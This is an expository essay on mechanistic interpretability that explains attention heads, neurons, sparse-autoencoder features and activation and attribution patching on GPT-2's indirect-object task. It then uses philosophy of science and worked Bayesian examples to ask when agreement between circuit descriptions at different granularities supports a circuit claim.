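# Convergent validity of circuit claims across attention heads, neurons and features

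## Heads, neurons, features and the circuits built from them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output from its input. Much of the work consists of circuit claims. A researcher picks one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and claims that a small set of the network's parts produces it. In a language model, those parts can be attention heads, individual neurons, or features, which are units that a second model learns from the first model's activations. These units differ in size, and the granularity of a description is the size of the units it uses. Researchers who describe one behaviour at several granularities often count agreement between the descriptions as support for the claim. In psychological testing, this kind of support is called convergent validity, which means that different methods of measuring the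 same thing give the same answer.

### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the MLP block (a small feed-forward network, short for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives; each adds its output to that vector. For one token position, write $a^{(i)}$ for the output of the attention block in layer $i$ and $m^{(i)}$ for the output of the MLP block. Then

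$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(0)}$ is the token's embedding. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing of its own and the blocks exchange information only through it. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix. The result is one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

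Since the stream is a sum, we can ask what each term contributes. Suppose a unit adds the vector $c$ to the stream at the last position, and let $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ be the unembedding vectors of the names Mary and John. The unit's direct contribution to the gap between the two names' logits is $c \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$, apart from a rescaling that the model applies just before the unembedding. Most units also have indirect effects, because later blocks take the changed stream as their input. No simple product captures these indirect effects, which is why circuit research relies heavily on interventions.

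### Attention heads and neurons

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the stream vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ by a matrix $W_V$, takes a weighted average of the results, and multiplies that average by a second matrix $W_O$. What the head adds to the stream at position $i$ is therefore

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ measures how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$, and the head computes it from the stream with two further matrices. The outputs of all the heads in a block add up to $a^{(i)}$, so each head adds a separate term to the stream. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144.

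An MLP block maps the stream vector to a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to it coordinate by coordinate, and maps the result back with an output matrix. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden vector after the nonlinear function and before the output matrix. If $n_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $w_k$ is the corresponding column of the output matrix, then, leaving out a constant,

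$$m = \sum_k n_k\, w_k$$

Each neuron adds more or less of one fixed direction. The hidden vector is typically four times as long as the stream vector. GPT-2 small has stream vectors of 768 numbers, so it has 3,072 neurons in each layer and 36,864 in total.

"Neuron" is also used more loosely, which has caused some confusion in comparisons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) and *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), count any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, including the coordinates of an MLP block's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues for the MLP's hidden coordinates instead, because one could rotate the residual stream, together with all the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behavior. A single coordinate of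 the stream or of a block's output therefore has no special standing, whereas a hidden coordinate does because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

### Features and the error term

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. This works if few of the concepts occur together. Each neuron then belongs to many combinations, so an observer can learn little from its activation alone. Marks and colleagues raise the same complaint about heads, and they looked for narrower units because a circuit of polysemantic parts shows where a computation happens but not clearly what it computes.

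The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few active features. Given an activation $x$, an SAE first computes the feature activations

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, the two $b$ terms are learned constants, and $g$ is usually a function that sets negative numbers to zero. It then rebuilds the vector:

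$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Feature $i$ contributes $f_i(x)\,v_i$, its activation times a fixed direction. Training penalises both the size of the leftover $\varepsilon(x)$ and the total size of the feature activations, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero on any one input. The model's architecture fixes the number of heads and neurons, but the researcher chooses the number of features. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, and gave each SAE 64 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions.

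The error term $\varepsilon(x)$ accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations in these SAEs. The equation above is false without it, so a circuit made only of features describes an approximation to the network. Marks and colleagues therefore keep the error terms in the circuit as separate nodes. These nodes account for what the features miss, but each is an entire vector with no interpretation. If much of a circuit's effect passes through them, part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

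A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE. It learns to reproduce what an MLP block computes, again through a few active features:

$$m(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input of the block, $m(x)$ its output, and $d_i$ the output direction of feature $i$. An SAE trained on the block's output reconstructs $m(x)$ from $m(x)$ itself. A transcoder predicts $m(x)$ from $x$, so it can replace the block.

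Researchers have not settled whether features are better units than neurons. In the study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable (in the looser sense of the word) than neurons. But in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, SAE features were no better than plain coordinates for locating the variables a model uses in a task, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. Arora and colleagues argue that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits, which other researchers had doubted. So no granularity can serve as the accepted standard for checking the others.

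### Circuits and the indirect-object task

Researchers can draw a model's computation as a graph whose nodes are units and whose edges carry one unit's output to another unit's input. A circuit is a small subgraph that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. Researchers also choose what counts as a node. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the nodes are heads and whole MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, while other researchers count it once. Two circuits for the same behaviour can therefore differ in size simply because researchers counted nodes differently.

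The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, where Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. They traced most of this performance to a circuit of 26 heads.

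Other accuracy figures for the same model are lower. Mueller and colleagues report 92%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a feature-level study, reports 79.7%. The gap presumably comes from different prompts and scoring rules, since the model can rate the right name as more probable than the other name but less probable than some third word. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model gave the indirect object an average probability of only 49%.

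### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is the basic experiment for finding which units matter. It needs two prompts that differ in one detail. The clean prompt here is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should continue with "John". Let $D$ be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and suppose, with invented numbers, that $D$ is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. The experiment then runs as follows.

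1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store all its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note that $D = -3$.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, for instance the output of one head at the last position, with the value stored from the clean run.
4. Let the rest of the computation continue from the altered activation, and read off the new $D$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other unit and position of interest.

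If the patch raises $D$ from −3 to 1.5, this one activation has restored 4.5 of the 6 points between the two prompts, or 75%. The experiment isolates the units that carry information about which name occurs twice. Both prompts are in English and both call for a name, so comparing them can't show how the model recognises either fact. The percentage can also mislead, because a patch that only removes the model's preference brings $D$ to 0, which counts as 50% restored.

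In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda takes two nearly identical prompts and patches the whole residual stream at one position at a time. In the early layers, the decisive information is at the position of the repeated name. Around layers 7 and 8, it moves to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction and put a corrupted activation into the clean run. This is a form of ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero, a mean, or its value on another input. Restoring a clean activation tests whether a unit is sufficient for the answer, while corrupting one tests whether the unit is necessary. Suppose two heads each carry the name and either one is enough. Patching one head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, but corrupting one head in the clean run changes nothing, because the other still supplies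 the name. If the model needs both heads, restoring one does nothing and corrupting one destroys the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among the names for these experiments. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, point out that there is little consensus on how to run them. The choice of corrupted prompt matters a good deal. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves the model with about equal probabilities for "John" and "Mary". Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, swap the subject and the indirect object, which reverses the right answer. A circuit found with one kind of pair need not match a circuit found with the other, even if the rest of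 the method is the same.

### Attribution scores

Each patch requires its own run of the model, and this becomes expensive when the units are small and numerous. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate. Let $z$ be the activation of some unit. Its attribution score is the difference between its two activations times a gradient:

$$s(z) = (z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial D}{\partial z}\right|_{\text{corr}}$$

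The gradient is the rate at which $D$ changes when $z$ changes slightly in the corrupted run. If a neuron has activation 0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 on the clean one, and the gradient is 0.4, the score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Patching this neuron should raise the logit difference by about 0.6. Two forward runs and one backward run give the scores of all units. Nanda estimates that for a 100-token prompt on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, this method takes about 30,000 times less compute than patching every head at every position.

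Scores of this kind are additive, which helps in any comparison of granularities. An MLP block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so the block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. With an SAE trained on the same output, the block's score is also the sum of the feature scores plus the score of the error term:

$$s(m) = \sum_k s(n_k) = \sum_i s(f_i) + s(\varepsilon)$$

The scores are additive only within a layer. An early unit may act through a later one, so a sum across layers could count the same effect twice.

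The method's weakness is that it treats the model as linear. If the output is insensitive to small changes in an activation but would respond to a large one, the gradient and the score are both near zero, even if the real patch would have a large effect. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two classes of failure in which the method misses important components. Nanda found the estimates decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but poor for the whole residual stream, and recommends using them to generate hypotheses. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution scores with true patching effects on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts and found a correlation of 0.006 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large.

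One refinement that recurs in the circuit literature is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), introduced by Hanna and colleagues. It scores each edge using the gradient averaged over several points (five in their experiments) on a straight line between the embeddings of the two inputs. A gradient that is zero at one end of the line is often nonzero elsewhere on it, so the average captures effects that a single gradient misses.

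Relevance patching (RelP), from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, keeps the activation difference used in attribution patching but replaces the gradient with another coefficient. It computes this coefficient by passing the output score backward through the network, under rules meant to conserve the total from layer to layer. RelP needs no more runs than attribution patching, and it reached a correlation of 0.956 in the GPT-2 Large comparison.

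Even a perfect estimate of each single patch would not guarantee a good circuit. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, EAP-IG did best on average, and exact patching of every edge did not always beat it. They suggest this happened because the exact method was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because scores for single edges may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Researchers therefore still need to test a candidate set of high-scoring units as a whole.

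### Faithfulness, completeness and necessity

The tests compare the model with mutilated versions of itself. Let $D(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model $M$, and $D(\varnothing)$ the average when the researcher ablates every unit. Let $D(C)$ be the average when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit $C$, and $D(M \setminus C)$ the average when the researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest intact. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues use these two measures:

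$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{D(C) - D(\varnothing)}{D(M) - D(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{D(M \setminus C) - D(\varnothing)}{D(M) - D(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit achieves alone, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness is the share that survives without the circuit. Its ideal value is 0, so, confusingly, a complete circuit has a low completeness score. The necessity of any set of units $U$, whether one head or a whole circuit, is the share of performance that disappears with it:

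$$\text{Necessity}(U) = \frac{D(M) - D(M \setminus U)}{D(M) - D(\varnothing)}$$

For a whole circuit this is 1 minus the completeness score. The table gives invented results for a small example.

| What the researcher ablates | Average logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 |
| Every unit | 0.5 |
| Everything outside the circuit | 3.7 |
| The circuit | 1.7 |
| One head in the circuit | 4.3 |

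The full range is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. The circuit alone reaches (3.7 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.8 of that range, which is the faithfulness score, and the rest of the model alone reaches (1.7 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.3, which is the completeness score. The circuit's necessity is therefore 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the single head's is (4.5 − 4.3) / 4 = 0.05. Faithfulness and completeness add up to more than 1, which suggests that the circuit and the rest of the model do some of the same work.

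The single head may still contribute to the output despite its low figure. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the main heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads then did the copying.

For this reason they set a stricter standard of completeness. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, ablating $K$ should affect the circuit and the full model alike, so that $|D(C \setminus K) - D(M \setminus K)|$ stays small. Their 26-head circuit had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's, or 87% of it. It did well on the stricter test when they chose $K$ at random or removed one class of heads at a time, but when they searched for the worst case, they found subsets with a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. They also tried a simpler circuit without several of the heads, which fell short of the full model by only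 0.1, yet random ablations easily showed that it was incomplete. Quite different circuits can therefore have high faithfulness scores.

The scores also depend on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set activations to zero, so they instead used averages over prompts with three unrelated names. Averages over the ordinary prompts would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit has to detect. Mueller and colleagues add that some researchers use faithfulness to look for units that improve performance, while others use it to look for units with any strong effect, including harmful ones. The 87% above also does not subtract the $D(\varnothing)$ baseline. Comparing faithfulness scores across granularities therefore requires the same measure, ablation and baseline.

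### Three descriptions of one behaviour

Suppose three teams study the indirect-object task in one model. One reports a circuit of heads, another of neurons and the third of features, and all three circuits score well on faithfulness. Heads and neurons lie in different blocks, so the first two teams cannot have found the same parts. They can agree only on something less direct, such as the layers and positions involved or the steps of the computation. The features may come from an SAE trained on the MLP outputs that the neurons produce, and all three teams may have used the same prompts and gradients. If the three circuits agree, how much more should anyone believe the claim?

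## Why agreement between descriptions can support a circuit claim

Agreement supports a claim to the extent that it would be unlikely if the claim were false. If three circuits for the indirect-object task agree, we need to ask how easily a model that works some other way could have produced the same three results. This reasoning is older than interpretability research, and its best-known sources are a paper on psychological testing and a series of experiments on molecules.

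### The argument from coincidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that validating a psychological test typically means confirming it by independent measurement procedures, because a test score reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait. In one early set of ratings, teachers' rated intelligence correlated at 0.63 with the rated quality of their voices, presumably because a general impression of each teacher influenced every judgement. Repeating the ratings would reproduce the error. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, so they place reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between maximally similar methods (reliability) to agreement between maximally different ones (validity). By this standard, running attribution patching again with new names in the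 same templates tests reliability. Comparing the result with a feature circuit comes closer to testing validity, but how much closer depends on what the two procedures share.

The standard example from physics is Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in one mole of a substance. In the early twentieth century, Perrin described thirteen procedures for determining it, based on phenomena as different as gases, the blue of the sky and Brownian motion (the constant jitter of small particles in a liquid). They gave much the same value, which would be an unlikely coincidence if there were no molecules to count. Coko (2019), in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*, reads the argument as concluding both that the values were correct and that the assumptions behind each procedure were sound. The agreement is striking partly because the procedures produced numbers, which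 could have differed in countless ways. Agreement between two circuit analyses that both point to "late layers, last position" is less striking because they had far fewer ways to differ.

This pattern is generally called robustness, and Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gives a simple formula for its value. If an argument is a chain that needs all $m$ of its steps, and each step fails independently with probability $p_0$, the argument succeeds with probability $(1-p_0)^m$. If the $m$ steps are instead separate lines of support for one conclusion, they all fail with probability $p_0^m$. With $p_0 = 0.3$ and $m = 3$, the chain succeeds about 34% of the time, while at least one of the separate lines holds more than 97% of the time. A feature circuit is partly a chain, because it needs an accurate SAE, accurate attribution scores and a correct reading of each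 feature.

The formula fails if the lines of support share a weakness. Wimsatt calls the resulting agreement illusory robustness and gives a case from biology. Twelve mathematical models of group selection (natural selection acting on whole groups) almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. But the biologist Michael Wade's experiments on flour beetles showed that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so a shared opinion can't explain the error.

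### A worked calculation

Bayes' rule gives a figure for how much agreement is worth. Let $H$ be the circuit claim, and let $R_k$ be a report from method $k$ that supports it. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid R_1,\dots,R_n)}{P(\neg H \mid R_1,\dots,R_n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{P(R_k \mid H)}{P(R_k \mid \neg H)}$$

In an invented example, a circuit claim has a prior probability of 0.2, and each method gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each positive result multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67.

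| Results | Odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| One report | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Two independent reports | 1.78 | 0.64 |
| Three independent reports | 4.74 | 0.83 |
| Two reports, the second copying the first half the time | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| One method reports the circuit, an independent one does not | 0.19 | 0.16 |

After three reports supporting the claim, there is still a 17% chance that it is false, much more than Wimsatt's formula might suggest. If the claim is false, all three methods wrongly support it with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The chance that the claim is false is higher than this because false claims were four times as common as true ones to begin with, and the methods also miss some of the true ones.

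The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. They are not independent if one method copies the other. Suppose the second method repeats the first method's result half the time and otherwise works independently. After a first report, the probability of a second is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is false. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.65, or 1.38, and the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.48 instead of the 0.64 it would reach with independent reports. *Shared Evidence*, a study of how people reason about several reports, describes this loss as redundancy, meaning that reports that rely on one item of evidence support a conclusion less than reports that rely on separate items.

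Copying does not weaken the evidence from disagreement. If the second method fails to find the circuit, it can't have been copying the first, so the probability drops to 0.16 whether or not the two methods are dependent. Researchers who suspect dependence should therefore discount agreement between the methods more than disagreement.

### Location, role and algorithm

The circuit claim $H$ usually has three parts: the layers, positions and units where the computation happens, the role of each unit, such as copying a name or suppressing one, and the algorithm that the units carry out together. Two descriptions can agree on the location and still leave the roles and the algorithm undecided.

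Two methods can agree on a head's location and measured effect without identifying its role. For example, both may show that a head in a late layer raises the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 1. The head could do this by adding 1 to the logit of "Mary", which promotes the right name, or by subtracting 1 from the logit of "John", which suppresses the wrong one.

Even when the role of each head is known, the algorithm can remain uncertain. Suppose earlier heads send a signal that makes later heads ignore "John". The signal might carry the name itself ("ignore John") or a position ("ignore the second name"). On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", both signals lead to the answer "Mary". To tell them apart, a researcher could patch the signal from this prompt into "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". If the signal carries the name,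 the model should now answer "Mary", and if it carries the position, the model should still answer "John". Locating the same heads in more studies would not reveal which signal the model uses.

Suppose the claimed location has a prior probability of 0.20, two roles fit that location equally well, and two algorithms fit each role equally well. The prior is then 0.10 for the location and a particular role, and 0.05 for the location, that role and a particular algorithm. If two independent reports concern only the location, they raise these probabilities to 0.64, 0.32 and 0.16. Every algorithm that fits the location gains support in the same proportion, so agreement on location gives no reason to prefer one over another.

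Brain imaging has the same difficulty. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygenation and magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracks the currents that neurons produce, so Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, count them as relatively independent evidence about which brain area is active. They are not independent evidence about what the area does, because researchers interpret both using the same hypotheses about which areas perform which functions. Similarly, two teams in circuit research may locate their units by different methods but label them by reading the same top-activating examples. Wimsatt describes a related mistake, the functional localization fallacy, in which researchers find a sharply defined unit and credit it with what a larger system does.

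### When varied evidence confirms less

Philosophers call the general principle the variety-of-evidence thesis. As Claveau and Grenier state it, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed that the thesis can fail.

In their type of model, a method either works and always gives the right answer, or is broken and gives a positive result with probability $a$ whether or not the claim is true. Let $r$ be the probability that a method works, and suppose that $r$, $a$ and the prior probability of the claim are all still 0.2. Two positive results from one method then have probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232 if the claim is true and 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 if it is false, which raises the claim's probability to 0.64. With one positive result from each of two separate methods, these probabilities are 0.36² = 0.130 and 0.16² = 0.026,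 which raises the claim's probability to only 0.56. Repeating one method gives more support here because a broken method would rarely give two positive results, so the second result is also evidence that the method works.

This reversal occurs only if $(1-r)(1-a)$ exceeds one half, so methods must usually be broken and broken methods must usually give negative results. It also requires a broken method's errors to vary from one use to the next, but circuit methods often have systematic errors. For example, a gradient that is flat at some activation will be flat there on every rerun, so the method will miss the same unit each time. Repeating the method on the same prompts then adds no evidence, although repeating it on new prompts might.

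Claveau proposed a case in which making sources gradually more independent lowers confirmation. Landes (2020) replied in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's measure of independence is inconsistent. *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities* reports failures of the variety of evidence thesis even when researchers use ranges of probability instead of exact values. So counting the granularities in a paper isn't enough to judge how well its circuit claim is supported. Researchers also have to explain how the results depend on one another.

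Hudson doubts the whole strategy, arguing that if one method is reliable we don't need the others, and if none is reliable, adding more gains nothing. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that this ignores degrees of support. In the worked calculation, each method wrongly supports 30% of false claims, yet agreement among three raises a claim's probability from 0.2 to 0.83. Hudson's objection holds for a method that is equally likely to report a circuit whether or not the circuit exists, because its reports leave the odds unchanged.

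Stegenga objects that different methods often give conflicting results and that scientists rarely have a rule for combining them. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that conflicting evidence lowers the probability of a claim by the same logic that lets agreement raise it, provided we can say roughly how much weight each method deserves. If we can't, they recommend suspending judgement. In the table above, the probability of a circuit claim is 0.16 when one method reports the circuit and the other fails to find it. But suppose the second method uses SAE features and much of the mechanism lies in the error term, so that the method detects a real circuit only half the time. Its failure is then weaker evidence against the circuit, and the probability is 0.32. A researcher who doesn't know the miss rate can't tell whether the conflicting results put the probability below its starting value of 0.2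 or well above it.

Stegenga also finds no general test for whether two methods' problematic assumptions are independent. Kuorikoski and Marchionni think scientists don't need one, since they can investigate each pair of methods separately. Neuroscientists came to trust functional MRI while they still poorly understood its physical basis, after experiments showed that direct electrical stimulation of a macaque's brain reliably produced the expected images. A comparable test for circuit methods would use a network whose mechanism the researcher already knows.

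Agreement between descriptions can raise confidence in the claim or in the methods, and Kuorikoski and Marchionni hold that how much it raises each depends on how credible each was beforehand. They rule out using the same agreement twice, first to establish a method and then, through the method's new credibility, to raise confidence in the claim further. For example, a team that validates its SAE by showing that its features recover the known indirect-object circuit should not then cite those features as new evidence for the circuit.

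### Which kind of variety counts

The objections leave open what makes two methods usefully different. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that methods are usefully different when they can rule out rival explanations, and that independence is the wrong standard. His main example is the early history of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water and suspected that their unusual shape was the cause. Pollen from other plants moved too, which ruled out shape. A vital force in living matter remained possible until Brown saw the same motion in powdered minerals.

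These experiments were far from independent, since they shared the water, the lighting and most of the apparatus. If one was misleading, the others probably were too. Each was valuable because it ruled out an explanation that the previous ones had not. In Schupbach's terms, a new test adds diversity when the favoured hypothesis would explain a positive result and a remaining rival would explain a negative one.

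His point also exposes a simplification in the worked calculation, which treated "the claim is false" as a single possibility. Its probability of 0.8 could consist of 0.2 for a specific artefact, such as a quirk of the prompt templates that makes the wrong heads look important, and 0.6 for everything else. If the first method reports the circuit with probability 0.9 under the artefact and 0.1 under the other alternatives, the weighted average is still 0.3, so one report still raises the claim's probability to 0.40. The table compares two possible second methods, which both have the same overall probabilities of reporting the circuit, 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false.

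| Second method | Report if the claim is true | Report if the artefact is the cause | Report if the claim is false for another reason | Claim after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to the artefact | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Mostly immune to the artefact | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

The two candidates are equally accurate on their own. But agreement with the sensitive one adds little support for the claim, and the artefact remains the more probable explanation, at 0.55. Agreement with the immune one supports the claim even more strongly than agreement between independent reports, which gives 0.64, because the immune one's errors occur where the first method makes few.

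Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept much of this but regard it as a separate strategy. Changing one feature of an experiment at a time rules out a suspected source of error and, if the result disappears, helps locate the fault. Changing as many features as possible also protects against errors that nobody has thought of. They add that independence need only hold for plausible common causes of error, not every conceivable one.

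On Schupbach's account, a change of granularity may not provide the kind of variety needed to support a circuit claim. If the rival explanation is a quirk of the templates, a neuron analysis on the same templates does not rule it out, whereas a second head analysis on newly written sentences could. A change of granularity helps test other rival explanations. Patching a whole head transfers all the information the head carries, so the effect might come from information other than the repeated name. Patching individual features of the head's output can test that possibility.

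### Parts and re-descriptions of one network

Perrin's procedures measured one quantity through separate physical processes. Heads, neurons and features, by contrast, belong to one network, and how they are related depends on which units a researcher compares. Neurons are parts of an MLP block, and SAE features can re-describe that block's output. Heads and neurons are separate parts, but one may take the other's output as input.

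Some agreement between a whole and its parts follows from arithmetic. Attribution scores add up within a layer, so if an MLP block scores 2.0, the scores of its neurons must also total 2.0 on the same prompts. Because the second result was certain given the first, it multiplies the odds by 1, and a claim with probability 0.40 stays at 0.40. Wimsatt distinguishes this kind of redundancy from that of independent routes to a conclusion, which make the conclusion more reliable. A quantity that we can reach only through another measurement adds no check on that measurement.

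*Does Evidential Variety Depend on How the Evidence Is Described?* (2022) argues that, under two recent Bayesian definitions of variety, merely rewording the same evidence can change which evidence counts as more varied. Under such a definition, a researcher could seem to gain variety by rewriting one set of activations in new units.

However, the arithmetic fixes only the total. The 2.0 might come from 20 neurons or be spread thinly over 3,072. A block with a score of zero might contain one neuron at +2 and another at −2, which the coarser analysis would miss. Many fine-grained descriptions fit each coarse one, a point Wimsatt makes about levels of organisation in general. So if a finer description shows that a few units account for the effect and respond to what the claim predicts, that counts as evidence because the result could have been different.

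Heads and neurons raise a different problem because they are different objects, so a claim about one isn't a claim about the other. Castellani, in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, distinguishes robustness arguments, such as Perrin's, from consilience arguments, in which a hypothesis gains support by explaining different kinds of facts. Agreement between a head circuit and a neuron circuit fits consilience better. For example, the heads might bring the repeated name to a position where later neurons respond to it, and a single algorithm would explain both findings. The findings would then support the algorithm directly, but only if the head analysis implies something more specific about the neurons than that they are also in the late layers.

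Interpretability researchers have the exact equations that connect a block to its neurons and features, whereas psychologists have no equations that connect two tests of honesty. Interpretability researchers can therefore work out before the comparison which agreements have to occur, and count only the others as evidence.

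## Checking whether the descriptions are independent

Most descriptions of the same network share more than the network itself. A head analysis and a feature analysis of the indirect-object task may use the same prompts, gradients and cut-off, and the team that ran the second has usually read the first. To check whether the two are independent, a researcher asks whether each shared element could have produced the agreement even if the circuit claim were false. The arithmetic is a good place to start because it guarantees some agreement.

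### What the arithmetic guarantees

Let $m$ be the output of an MLP block at one position, and let $\Delta$ stand for the value on the clean prompt minus the value on the corrupted one. When an SAE rebuilds $m$, the constant in its equation cancels in the difference:

$$\Delta m = \sum_i \Delta f_i\, v_i + \Delta\varepsilon$$

The block's attribution score is $\Delta m \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the logit difference $D$ with respect to $m$ in the corrupted run. Multiplying out gives

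$$s(m) = \sum_i \Delta f_i\,(v_i \cdot g) + \Delta\varepsilon \cdot g$$

With the error term held fixed, a small increase in $f_i$ moves $m$ along $v_i$, so the chain rule gives $\partial D/\partial f_i = v_i \cdot g$. Each feature's term in the sum is therefore its attribution score, and the last term is the error's score. The same steps work for a transcoder, with its output directions $d_i$ in place of $v_i$, and for the block's neurons, which have no error term because $\Delta m = \sum_k \Delta n_k\, w_k$ holds exactly.

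The identity holds only if every score uses the same prompts, $D$ and gradient. The gradient stays the same if the researcher inserts the SAE without changing the network's output. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does this by adding the SAE's reconstruction to the activation and subtracting a copy that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead computes the error term on the clean input and holds it fixed. Running the network on the reconstruction alone, without the error term, changes the gradient, so the totals can differ. Averaging the gradient over several points, as EAP-IG does, preserves the identity if every unit uses the same points.

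Two analyses with equal totals may select different parts. Suppose a block's output consists of three active features and the error term contributes nothing. A researcher keeps every unit whose score is above 1 or below −1.

| Unit | Attribution score | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | +3.0 | Yes |
| Feature 2 | −2.8 | Yes |
| Feature 3 | +0.1 | No |
| Whole block | +0.3 | No |

A feature analysis would place this block in the circuit and a component analysis would leave it out, although the feature scores add up exactly to the block's score. The block pushes the answer strongly in both directions (+3.1 and −2.8), and the effects nearly cancel. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately shows the cancellation. Conversely, thirty features with scores of 0.1 give a block a score of 3.0, so the block passes the cut-off but none of its features do.

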